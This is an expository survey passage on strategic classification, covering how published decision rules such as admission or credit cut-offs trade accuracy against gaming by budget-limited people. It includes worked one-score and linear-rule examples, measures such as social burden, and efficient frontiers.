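# Accuracy versus resistance to gaming in strategic classification when agents have limited budgets

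## The decision-maker, the people scored and the problem of gaming

Strategic classification is the study of how to choose a decision rule that still sorts cases well after people who know the rule have responded to it. The field lies between machine learning and economics. In a typical problem, a bank, school or email provider publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case based on observable information. People then spend money, time or effort changing the information it uses, in the hope of being accepted.

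Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, analysed surveys of more than 70,000 people in 27 nations. They found that children from homes with many books got about three more years of schooling than children from bookless homes, after allowing for their parents' education, occupation and class. A school could therefore use the number of books in a child's home to help identify promising pupils. But Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, which introduced the problem under its present name, pointed out that books are cheap, and parents who learn that the school counts them can buy an attic full and leave them unread.

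The number of books in a home predicted schooling because it was a proxy for something else, which Evans and colleagues took to be a family's habit of reading. In their Australian data, only 2% of parents with a hundred or more books never read. They thought a family was unlikely to have many books without reading, though it could happen if, say, the family inherited a library from an aunt. An admissions rule that counts books makes this mismatch likely. They also valued the measure because books cost little, so the number reflects taste more than income, but the low price also makes the number easy to fake.

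Buying the unread books is gaming, which means changing observed features to get a better decision without changing the outcome the rule is meant to predict. Gaming need not be dishonest or forbidden. A family that takes up reading because of the school's policy is not gaming, since the child may do better as a result. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes features that cause the outcome from features that only accompany it. Work on resisting gaming usually assumes that changes to features never affect the outcome.

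### The game in words and symbols

The decision-maker commits to a rule and announces it before seeing anyone. Each person looks at the rule and their own features, decides whether and how much to change those features, and presents the result. The rule then accepts or rejects the person based on the features presented. The decision is accurate if it matches the truth about the person before any changes. A family that had 20 books and bought 80 more looks to the school like a family with 100 books, but admitting the child is correct only if this child, from a 20-book home, will do well.

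Write x for a person's features, which may be one number or a long list, and y for the label, the fact that the decision-maker wants to predict: y = 1 for a qualified person and y = 0 for an unqualified one. The decision-maker sees features and has to guess the label. A scoring rule is a published function that turns features into a score s(x), and through the score into a decision. The cut-off t is the score at or above which the rule accepts:

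f(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

The cost function c(x, x′) gives the cost of moving from features x to features x′, which is zero if the features stay the same. Podimata finds two families of cost function in most of the literature. In the first, the cost is proportional to the distance between x and x′. In the second, known as separable, each set of features has its own cost, and the cost of moving is the difference between the two. The number of books a person owns fits the separable family, because going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 more books and getting rid of books costs nothing.

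A person's budget B is the most that they can or will spend on such changes. Their best response, written Δ(x), is the change that serves them best, given the published rule. For someone who wants only acceptance and has B to spend, it works out like this:

- If f(x) = 1 already, stay at x.
- If f(x) = 0 and some accepted x′ costs no more than B to reach, move to the cheapest one.
- If every accepted x′ costs more than B, stay at x.

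A person who cannot reach the cut-off gains nothing by getting nearer to it, and so spends none of their budget.

Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y, which is how often the rule is right when nobody games it. Accuracy after gaming is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = y, since gaming changes the features from x to Δ(x) but doesn't change the label y.

Some models limit spending without an explicit budget. Hardt and colleagues give a person +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, less whatever they spend. Moving from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2, so nobody spends 2 or more to do it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) has the same condition, with a general gain u in place of the 2. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), the agent has both a reward for acceptance and a separate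 budget B. In all of these models, a limit on spending determines who can cross the decision boundary.

In these models, the decision-maker usually knows the cost function and the value that people put on acceptance, but not the original x. When a household has exactly the required number of books, the school cannot tell whether the household always had them.

### Why the order of moves matters

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) sees that commitment before responding. We solve the game backwards by working out how people would respond to each possible rule, then picking the rule that does best after they respond. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) still describes the Stackelberg game as the typical model of the field.

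Much early work on data manipulated by adversaries assumed a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) argued in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that this assumption is often too pessimistic. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking honest mail, and these goals are not exact opposites. A decision-maker who prepares for the greatest possible damage may therefore choose a worse rule than necessary.

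Both sides might instead move at once, neither having seen the other's choice. The natural solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, worked out when such an equilibrium exists and is unique. Relying on it requires strong assumptions: both players must be rational, each must know the other's costs, and there must be only one equilibrium. If there are several, players who aim at different ones can both end up arbitrarily badly off. The spammer must also know nothing about the filter before writing the email. A spammer who can send test messages and see which get through breaks that condition, which is why Brückner and Scheffer let the filter move first and the spammer respond.

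Moving first also gives the decision-maker some influence over how much people game the rule. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) compares two ways of setting a rule. In the first, the decision-maker repeatedly refits the rule as people adapt, until it is the best fit to the data it produces. This rule is called a retraining fixed point. In the second, the decision-maker anticipates how people will respond and announces the rule that will be most accurate after they do, called the commitment optimum. In the paper's model, the commitment optimum puts less weight on manipulable data than the fixed point does. People then have less reason to manipulate the data, so the data become more informative.

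The gentler rule works only if the decision-maker sticks to it. Once people have responded to it, the data are good enough that the decision-maker will be tempted to use them more heavily, which would bring the gaming back. A single bank among many may be unable to resist, since using credit data less than its rivals do puts it at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore also read the fixed point as a forecast of what a competitive market will produce.

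Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that adapts more slowly is in effect the leader, even if the other side announces its rule first. If a platform retrains every few hours and its users adjust once a week, the users lead, and they do best to plan for the platform's reaction. Ride-sharing drivers, for example, have sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and come back when fares had gone up. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that in one standard setting, logistic regression with labels that people cannot change, both sides prefer the outcome in which the people lead. Having the decision-maker move first is thus a modelling choice, and it suits a rule that stays in force for months better than one that changes overnight.

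### Where the subject came from

This worry is older than machine learning. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a regularity in past data will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had seen this happen at the Bank. In 1970 he and his colleagues found a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates in Britain, and the Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for the broad measure of money. Goodhart attributed much of this to the new regime, which had led banks to compete for deposits.

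In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) compares the law with a similar argument by the economist Robert Lucas and finds Goodhart more pessimistic. Lucas thought forecasters could avoid the problem by building people's likely reaction to a policy into the model, which is also the approach strategic classification takes.

In computer science, spam prompted work on this problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers beat early filters by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and how they answered each repair to the filter with a new trick. Methods for data that drift over time did not solve the problem, because they do not allow the drift to depend on the filter. The paper models a spammer who alters a message only when the alteration costs less than getting through is worth. For example, a spammer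 will not change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. In the model, the spammer adapts to a filter designed without manipulation in mind, and the filter then makes the last move by adapting to the spammer.

Brückner and Scheffer reversed that order in 2011, and Hardt and colleagues later applied the leader-and-follower game to people instead of spam. Dalvi and colleagues had let only malicious senders change their messages, but when a rule scores people, such as applicants to a school, a qualified person whom it would otherwise reject also has a strong reason to game it. Hardt and colleagues also gave a learning algorithm for separable costs and tested it on spam data.

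Economists had already studied much the same problem under other names. In Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model, gaming need not destroy any information. If better candidates find it easier to send a high signal, they send higher ones, and an observer can still tell everybody apart. Frankel and Kartik build instead on a framework from Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel (1996), in which people differ both in the quality that the decision-maker cares about and in their skill or willingness to game. A high score may then come from a good applicant or a practised gamer, and the decision-maker cannot tell which from the score alone.

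### Why secrecy was an unsatisfactory answer

A decision-maker could try to prevent gaming by keeping the rule secret, and credit scorers have long defended secrecy on those grounds. Hardt and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on it: details leak, outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from its decisions, and where the public has an interest in how decisions are made, openness is desirable in itself and sometimes required by law. Secrecy also does not stop people from trying to game the rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants who cannot see the rule still manipulate their features as best they can.

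Secrecy may still be useful. Hardt and colleagues allow that their analysis might show it to be necessary in some cases. Brückner and colleagues say that assuming a fully informed opponent is usually pessimistic, since email providers and card companies don't publish full accounts of their defences. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that releasing part of the rule can improve accuracy. The fully published rule is best understood as the hard case, and a rule that still works when everyone knows it does not depend on secrecy.

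### One score and one cut-off

A small hypothetical example, based on the definitions above, makes the damage easy to measure. Each person has a single score x, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person with score x is qualified with probability x, so someone who scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being qualified.

Suppose first that nobody games. A rule with cut-off t rejects everyone below t, which is right with probability 1 − x, and accepts everyone else, which is right with probability x. Adding up over the population gives

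clean accuracy = ∫₀ᵗ (1 − x) dx + ∫ₜ¹ x dx = (t − t²/2) + (1/2 − t²/2) = 1/2 + t − t².

Accuracy is highest at t = 0.5, where it equals 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Even the best rule is right just 75% of the time, because the score gives only the probability of each outcome.

Now suppose people can change their scores. Doing so uses up budget equal to the size of the change, everyone has a budget of 0.2, and the decision-maker leaves the cut-off at 0.5. A person at 0.3 can just reach it, so everyone from 0.3 up to 0.5 moves to exactly 0.5. Everyone else stays where they are, because they either can't reach the cut-off or already meet it. The rule now accepts everyone whose original score was 0.3 or more, as a cut-off of 0.3 would without gaming, and its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.71.

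The four lost percentage points all come from the people who moved. They make up a fifth of the population, and on average 40% of them are qualified. Rejecting them all was correct for the 60% who are unqualified, which contributed 12 points to accuracy (0.2 × 0.6). Accepting them all is correct for the 40% who are qualified, which contributes 8 points (0.2 × 0.4). Their move also changed what a score of 0.5 means. Half the people with that score were qualified in the old data, but only 40% are now.

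The decision-maker could end gaming by ignoring the score and accepting everyone. Nobody would then have a reason to change their score, but the rule would be right only 50% of the time. With the cut-off left at 0.5, the rule is right 71% of the time, but a fifth of the population spends something on gaming it. The question is how much accuracy a decision-maker must give up to resist gaming.

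## How an agent with a limited budget responds to a rule

In the one-score example, people would spend no more than 0.2 to reach the cut-off. This could be because they had no more to spend or because acceptance was worth only 0.2 to them. Papers on strategic classification use both kinds of limit, and whether the choice between them matters depends on what the rule rewards.

A hard-budget agent can spend up to B on changing features and gains nothing from what is left over, but takes the cheapest of equally good moves. If R(x′) is the reward for presenting features x′, this agent chooses x′ to

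maximise R(x′), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ B.

A cost-benefit agent has no fixed limit but values whatever remains unspent, and so chooses x′ to

maximise R(x′) − c(x, x′).

### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the rule only accepts or rejects, and acceptance is worth u more than rejection. If a rejected agent moves at all, its best move is to the cheapest accepted point. Let m be the cost of getting there. A cost-benefit agent gains u − m by moving, so it moves if m is less than u and otherwise stays put. A hard-budget agent with B = u does the same, so for yes-or-no decisions the gain from acceptance acts as the budget.

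The size of this budget depends on how a paper defines the payoffs. It is 2 for Hardt and colleagues, whose payoffs are +1 and −1. It is 1 in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli and colleagues, 2019), where acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) point out in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* that a gain of 2 with cost c leads to the same choices as a gain of 1 with cost c/2, so the larger budget does not by itself let agents move further. When the cost exactly equals the gain, Hardt and colleagues have the agent stay, while Milli and colleagues count the agent as accepted. This difference has no effect on accuracy when scores are spread continuously, as in the one-score example, because almost nobody is exactly at the limit.

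Costs can rise nonlinearly with distance. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), the cost is γ times the squared distance and acceptance is worth 1, so an agent moves only if the threshold is closer than √(1/γ). With γ = 25 that distance is 0.2, the same as in the one-score example. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) points out that, for any cost that never falls with distance, the decision-maker can predict who moves by knowing only the greatest distance an agent would move to be accepted, not the whole cost curve.

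The two models can still give different predictions when the stakes change. If a lender doubles the size of its loans, approval becomes worth more and cost-benefit agents will spend more to get it, while hard-budget agents still have the same budget B. An agent with both a reward and a separate budget, as in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, is limited by whichever is smaller.

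### How far a budget can raise a linear score

Most scoring rules use several features. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

To find out who can reach the cut-off t, we need the largest score increase possible within a budget, which depends on how the costs of changing different features combine.

The usual assumption is Euclidean cost, where a change costs the straight-line distance between the old and new features. If d is the change, the score rises by w·d = |w| |d| cos θ, where |w| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. An agent with budget B can make |d| at most B, and does best by moving in the direction of w, so that cos θ = 1. The largest gain is therefore

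B × |w|.

For example, if w = (3, 4) and B = 0.2, the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the largest gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The agent gets it by moving 0.2 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which changes the features by (0.12, 0.16). The gain from this change is 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0.

If the cut-off is 5, people with original scores of at least 4 but below 5 move, and everyone else stays where they are. Someone at (0.8, 0.5) has a score of 4.4 and needs 0.6 more. They move 0.6/5 = 0.12, to (0.872, 0.596), and leave 0.08 of the budget unspent. Someone at (0.5, 0.6) scores 3.9 and can't reach 5, so they spend nothing. All the movers end up with a score of exactly 5 but have different features, because each takes the shortest route from where they started.

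The alternative is per-unit costs, where raising feature i by one unit costs aᵢ and the agent pays for each feature separately. Spending an amount b on feature i raises it by b/aᵢ, and so raises the score by b × wᵢ/aᵢ. Every unit of budget does most good on the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, so the agent spends everything there. The largest gain is

B × the largest wᵢ/aᵢ.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) derives this response for rules without negative weights. Its examples of such costs are hours of test preparation and tuition for certification courses. In its model, changing features can also make an agent better qualified, but this doesn't alter the response because the agent considers only the cost and the decision.

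With w = (3, 4), B = 0.2 and both features costing 1 per unit, the agent spends the whole budget on the second feature. The change is (0, 0.2) and the gain is 0.8. If the second feature costs 2 per unit, the ratios of weight to cost are 3 and 2. The agent then switches to the first feature, even though the second has the larger weight, and the gain falls to 0.6.

With Euclidean costs, agents change every feature that carries weight, but with per-unit costs they change only one, so the choice of cost function affects which data become unreliable. The Euclidean assumption is convenient but sometimes implausible. An agent who has already moved 0.2 on one feature can move 0.02 on another at an extra cost of about 0.001, as if a month of test preparation made the first few hours of an unrelated course almost effortless. Per-unit costs seem more natural when the cost of one change doesn't depend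 on the others.

Both formulas are special cases of a more general one from Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld. They show that the largest gain is the distance an agent's budget allows times the "dual norm" of the weights, which is the most that one unit of distance can add to the score. For Euclidean distance the dual norm is the length of w, and for per-unit costs it is the best ratio of weight to cost.

These results depend on the rule being linear. If the boundary between acceptance and rejection is curved, the best direction for an agent to move depends on where it starts. There is generally no simple formula for the response, so *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) uses a separate routine to compute it.

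### When the reward rises with the score

Under a yes-or-no rule, multiplying all the weights and the cut-off by ten changes nobody's behaviour, because the score gap a person has to close and the score each unit of budget adds both grow tenfold. Many rules, however, give larger rewards for higher scores. A lender may offer a lower interest rate for each extra point, or a platform may show higher-scoring sellers more often. The size of the weights then determines how much a person gains from a given change, and the two models of a budget make different predictions.

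Suppose the reward is the score itself, w·x. An agent with a hard budget B uses all of it, however small the weights are, because any unused budget could raise the score further. Under Euclidean costs, the agent moves a distance B in the direction of w, and halving every weight changes neither the distance nor the direction. A rule removes this incentive only if it gives zero weight to every feature the agent can change.

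Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use a budget of this kind. In their main example, a student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers, and the teacher decides how much the test and the homework count. Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change what the student does, but changing the balance between them can. Suppose that a unit of studying adds 2 points to both marks, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 3 points to just one. If only the test counts, cheating earns 3 points and studying earns 2, so the student cheats. If each counts for half, studying earns 2 points and cheating or copying earns 1.5, so the student studies. When students have a hard budget, the teacher can use the weights to redirect their effort but not to reduce the total.

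Cost-benefit agents react to the size of the weights as well. Say the cost of a change d is |d|²/(2ε), where a larger ε means cheaper changes. The agent maximises

w·d − |d|²/(2ε).

Setting the derivative to zero gives w − d/ε = 0, so the move d = εw is proportional to the weights. *Performative Prediction* (2020) uses this response to simulate loan applicants who adjust features such as their number of open credit lines but can't change their age. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) writes the cost as c|d|², which gives a move of the same form, w/(2c). That paper applies the formula to a rule that only accepts or rejects. This is a simplification, because people who are already accepted or have no hope of acceptance would have no reason to move under such a rule.

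The table compares the two kinds of agent, using B = 0.2 and ε = 0.04 so that both start from the same move.

| Weights | Hard-budget agent: distance moved | Hard-budget agent: score gained | Cost-benefit agent: distance moved | Cost-benefit agent: score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

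Halving a rule's weights halves the points a hard-budget agent gains by gaming, but it also halves the score differences that come from people's true features, so the gamed part of the score stays the same size relative to those differences. For a cost-benefit agent, the gamed part becomes half as large relative to them. Making a rule less sensitive to features therefore reduces gaming by cost-benefit agents but not by hard-budget agents.

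The decline in the last two columns is smooth because the cost is quadratic. If costs are per-unit and the reward is still linear, a cost-benefit agent compares wᵢ/aᵢ with 1. If the ratio is above 1, each unit spent returns more than one unit of reward, so the agent keeps spending until something else stops them. If it is below 1, the agent spends nothing. Shrinking the weights would then have no effect until the ratio fell below 1, at which point the gaming would stop all at once.

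Kleinberg and Raghavan remark in a footnote that an agent who pays a fixed cost per unit of effort is "in a sense equivalent" to one with a budget, because for every cost some budget produces the same behaviour. That is true for any one rule, but the matching budget changes with the rule. Suppose effort e costs 1 per unit and earns a reward of w√e. The agent's best choice is e = (w/2)², so the matching budget is 1 when w = 2 but only 0.25 when w = 1. This change does not affect their main results, because whether a teacher can induce a given kind of effort does not depend on the size of the budget. However, the change matters a great deal to a decision-maker who hopes to reduce gaming by flattening the rule.

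Which model fits better depends partly on the people involved. A hard budget is plausible for a student who has a fixed number of weeks before an exam and little else to do with them. It is less plausible for a loan applicant, who can keep any money they don't spend on improving their credit file.

With a linear reward, identical agents all make the same move. For example, if w = (3, 4), every agent with a hard budget of B = 0.2 gains exactly 1.0. Their order stays the same, and a decision-maker who knows B can subtract the extra point, so the spending is wasted. Gaming changes the order only if some agents can move further than others.

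### Other ways to limit what agents can do

Several papers leave out the value of acceptance and directly limit which moves an agent can make. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, start with agents who weigh costs against benefits, then switch to an explicit budget constraint, c(x, x′) ≤ B. Their agents might be applicants for social services who misreport their income or number of dependents. They prove that when agents are judged on a single score and cost rises with distance, a cut-off accepts the same people under gaming as some lower cut-off would if nobody gamed. In their one-score example, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts everyone whose true score is at least 0.3. A large enough budget makes the rule useless because everyone can reach the cut-off, as they could in this example if B were 0.5.

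*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, by Chen, Liu and Podimata, lets each agent report any features within a distance δ of the true ones, a set called a ball of radius δ. The decision-maker knows the radius but not what the agent is trying to achieve. The model also covers many agents who weigh the benefit of acceptance against the effort of changing their features. For example, an agent who values acceptance at 0.2 and loses 1 for each unit of distance moved will never move further than 0.2, so a ball of that radius contains every move they would make.

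A manipulation graph replaces distances with a list of possible moves. Each possible set of features is a point in the graph, and an arrow from x to x′ means that an agent with features x can present x′ instead. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, credit the idea to Zhang and Conitzer (2021). A rejected agent moves to an accepted point if an arrow leads there, and otherwise stays put. Drawing an arrow wherever c(x, x′) ≤ B turns any cost function with a budget B into such a graph. Graphs can also describe limits unrelated to distance. For instance, a borrower might be able to get another credit card or change jobs, but be unable to make smaller adjustments in between.

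Cohen and colleagues limit the number of arrows leaving each point to k, which is different from limiting spending. A ball around a continuous score contains infinitely many points, so no finite k can describe it. Even a person with only three options may find all of them expensive. A plain graph also has no costs, so it can show who gets accepted after gaming but not how much they spent. Measuring that spending requires adding costs to the arrows.

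### Agents who want the rule to be wrong

Research on adversarial robustness studies a harsher problem: how to protect a classifier from small changes designed to make it err, such as an alteration to a photograph of a panda that makes the software label it a gibbon. Like a strategic agent, the attacker has a limited budget, usually a ball around the true input, but the attacker gains from any mistake, so the game is zero-sum. In admissions, this would mean that unqualified applicants try to get in and qualified applicants try to get rejected.

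*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) puts strategic and adversarial classification into one model by giving each person a number r, the value they place on acceptance. If r = 0 for everyone, nobody has a reason to change their features, and if r = 1 for everyone, the result is ordinary strategic classification. The adversarial case has r = 1 for unqualified people and r = −1 for qualified ones. A negative r can be realistic. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some workers without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a test, because a positive result could cost them their income.

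Nearly all applicants for loans or school places want to be accepted, which makes them much less harmful than adversaries. If a qualified person games their way past the cut-off, the decision is still correct. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that gaming therefore hurts the decision-maker only when the person is unqualified.

The one-score example shows how large the difference can be. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a budget of 0.2, ordinary strategic agents reduce accuracy from 75% to 71%. Now suppose that people know whether they are qualified and want the rule to be wrong. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the unqualified move up and get accepted, while the qualified are happy to stay and be rejected. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the qualified move down and the unqualified stay. The rule is wrong about every person between 0.3 and 0.7, and its accuracy is

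∫₀^0.3 (1 − x) dx + ∫_0.7^1 x dx = 0.255 + 0.255 = 0.51.

No other cut-off does better against these adversaries, because they push in both directions. Strategic agents all push upwards, so the decision-maker can compensate by raising the cut-off.

A decision-maker could prepare for adversaries as a precaution, but this can reduce accuracy. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured the loss on a standard set of photographs in ten categories. An image classifier with ordinary training labelled 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. One trained to withstand adversaries labelled 79.8% of the same pictures correctly, and 45.5% under the attacks it was trained for. Against opponents who benefited from only one particular wrong label for each category, its accuracy averaged 69.9%. Much of its training had gone into resisting attacks that such opponents would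 never make.

Those figures don't apply directly to loans or admissions. With ten categories there are nine wrong labels, and an opponent may care about only one of them. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer for each person, so knowing people's motives helps only because the classifier doesn't have to guard against qualified people trying to be rejected. A classifier trained against the wrong kind of opponent may also be vulnerable to the real one, though for most scoring rules it is fairly safe to assume that people want to be accepted.

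## What counts as accuracy, what counts as gaming, and the frontier between them

We need measures of both accuracy and gaming to work out how much accuracy a decision-maker must give up to resist gaming. Researchers use two measures of accuracy and at least four of gaming, and a rule that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

### Six measures of the same rule

The table applies the measures to two cut-offs in the one-score example, where everyone has a budget of 0.2.

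| Measure | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75% | 71% |
| Accuracy after gaming | 71% | 75% |
| Share of people who move | 20% | 20% |
| Gaming expenditure | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy lost to gaming | 4 points | −4 points |
| Social burden | 0.042 | 0.114 |

The two accuracy measures differ only in whether the rule classifies people by their original features or their changed ones. With a cut-off of 0.7 and no gaming, the rule accepts everyone at 0.7 or above, and its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.71. With gaming, it accepts everyone whose original feature is 0.5 or above, and its accuracy is 0.75.

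A decision-maker can estimate clean accuracy from records made before people had a reason to game. Accuracy after gaming has to be forecast, and the forecast is only as good as the decision-maker's knowledge of agents' costs and budgets. Both measures treat a wrongful acceptance and a wrongful rejection as equally bad, which won't suit every decision-maker. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) instead scores a rule by the number of qualified people it accepts minus the number of unqualified people it accepts.

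The share of people who move is the simplest measure of gaming, but it counts someone who spends 0.01 the same as someone who spends 0.2. Gaming expenditure accounts for this difference by averaging the amount spent on changing features over the whole population. In the example, a fifth of the population moves and spends 0.1 on average, so expenditure is 0.02 per person.

Both measures fall to zero when nobody can reach the cut-off. If the scale ran above 1, a cut-off of 1.3 would produce no gaming, because even someone who started at 1 could reach only 1.2. Accepting everyone would also produce no gaming. The measures therefore can't distinguish a rule nobody needs to game from one nobody can game. They also rely on the assumption that people spend only when they will succeed, whereas real applicants sometimes pay for test preparation and fail anyway.

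Accuracy lost to gaming is clean accuracy minus accuracy after gaming. It measures harm to the decision-maker, not what people spend. If half the movers were qualified, accepting them all would be right as often as rejecting them all, so the loss would be zero however much they had spent. The loss can also be negative, as it is at 0.7, where the rule is more accurate with gaming than without it. A useless rule can have zero loss, since accepting everyone is right 50% of the time whether or not people game.

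Social burden is the average minimum cost that a truly qualified person would have to pay to be accepted. In symbols, it is the average of

min c(x, x′) over all accepted x′,

taken over people with y = 1. Qualified people are more common at high scores, with density 2x in the one-score example, so a cut-off of 0.7 has a social burden of

∫₀^0.7 (0.7 − x) 2x dx = 0.7³/3 ≈ 0.114.

Much of the social burden is spending that never happens. A qualified person at 0.1 would need to spend 0.6 to reach the cut-off but has a budget of only 0.2, so they spend nothing and still add 0.6 to the total before averaging. Qualified people actually spend about 0.023 on average, a fifth of the social burden. If some qualified people could not meet the requirement however much they spent, the social burden would be infinite.

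Milli and colleagues introduced social burden and chose it partly because it doesn't depend on people responding optimally, which they consider a strong assumption. They could have measured the benefit qualified people get, net of costs, but that figure means little if people misjudge the rule. They left out unqualified people because they weren't sure that making acceptance easier would help them, since a loan can harm a borrower who later defaults. A reader who cares about all wasted spending will also want gaming expenditure, which includes what unqualified people spend.

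### Dominated rules and the efficient frontier

Once we have chosen one measure of accuracy and one of gaming, we can discard any rule that another available rule dominates, without deciding how much each measure matters. A rule dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining rules form the efficient frontier, or Pareto frontier.

Here are four invented rules, with invented figures.

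| Rule | Accuracy after gaming | Gaming expenditure | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| B | 75% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| C | 74% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D | 70% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

We first compare A, B, C and D on accuracy after gaming and on gaming expenditure. B dominates C because it is more accurate and leads people to spend less. Nothing dominates A, which is the most accurate, or D, which has the lowest expenditure. Nothing dominates B either, because A leads to more spending and D is less accurate. The frontier is therefore A, B and D. Choosing among them requires a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in spending.

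A frontier depends on the class of rules under consideration, the budget and the pair of measures. Changing any of these can change which rules survive:

- **The measures.** If we replace gaming expenditure with social burden, A dominates B and C dominates D. The frontier becomes A and C, so the rule that we struck out is back and two of the survivors are gone.
- **The class of rules.** If the law forbids one of the features that B uses, B is no longer available. Nothing else dominates C on accuracy and expenditure, so the frontier on those measures becomes A, C and D.
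- **The budget.** Suppose people's budgets double, A's accuracy falls to 72% with expenditure of 0.10, and B's accuracy falls to 73% with expenditure of 0.06. B now dominates A, which had been the most accurate rule.

A claim that a rule is efficient means little until we know how accuracy is measured, how gaming is measured, and which rules are being compared. For instance, a cut-off on one score may be efficient among such cut-offs but dominated by a rule that uses a second feature.

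### When accuracy after gaming costs nothing

Gaming does not always force a decision-maker to accept a less accurate rule. Suppose everyone has the same budget, the decision-maker knows what it is, and the rule is linear. Let t be the cut-off the decision-maker would choose if nobody gamed, and let G be the most anyone can raise their score within the budget. The decision-maker can preserve accuracy by announcing a cut-off of t + G.

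Anyone whose original score is at least t can now reach the cut-off, and anyone below t falls short even with their whole budget. The shifted rule therefore accepts exactly the people the original rule would accept without gaming, so its accuracy after gaming equals the original rule's clean accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues prove this for per-unit costs, and also show that if the original rule was the most accurate linear rule without gaming, the shifted one is the most accurate linear rule with it. The argument relies only on G being the same for everyone, so it also works for Euclidean costs.

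In the one-score example, the best clean cut-off is 0.5 and G is 0.2, so the shifted cut-off is 0.7 and accuracy after gaming returns to 75%. For the two-feature rule with weights (3, 4), Euclidean costs and a budget of 0.2, G is 1.0 and the cut-off rises from 5 to 6. An applicant with a score of 4.4, who could previously get in by gaming, can no longer reach the cut-off, while one with 5.2, who already passed without gaming, must now spend 0.8/5 = 0.16 to get in.

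Shifting the cut-off works only if scores have room to rise. Suppose a lender considers a bad loan nine times as costly as a missed good one, and so would lend only to people at 0.9 or above. The shifted cut-off would be 1.1, but the scale stops at 1. With a cut-off of 1, everyone at 0.8 or above can get a loan, including those below 0.9, whom the lender wanted to reject. A test on which many good candidates already get full marks has the same problem.

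Even when shifting the cut-off works, people still spend money to move. In the one-score example, a fifth of the population moves whether the cut-off is 0.5 or 0.7, and spending averages 0.02 per person. The people who spend start with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 under the first cut-off, and between 0.5 and 0.7 under the second. The higher cut-off makes better applicants spend money to distinguish themselves from people who would otherwise copy them.

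Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on which two measures are compared. If they are accuracy after gaming and spending on gaming, 0.7 dominates 0.5, because it is more accurate and people spend no more. If social burden replaces spending, neither dominates. Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict between accuracy and social burden holds for a broad family of costs.

Clean accuracy and accuracy after gaming also conflict. If a decision-maker sets the cut-off at 0.7 and nobody games, they will reject everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, 60% of whom are qualified, and be right only 71% of the time. This could easily happen when a rule is new. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations, and suggest raising the cut-off gradually because such knowledge spreads slowly.

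### When changing a feature improves the person

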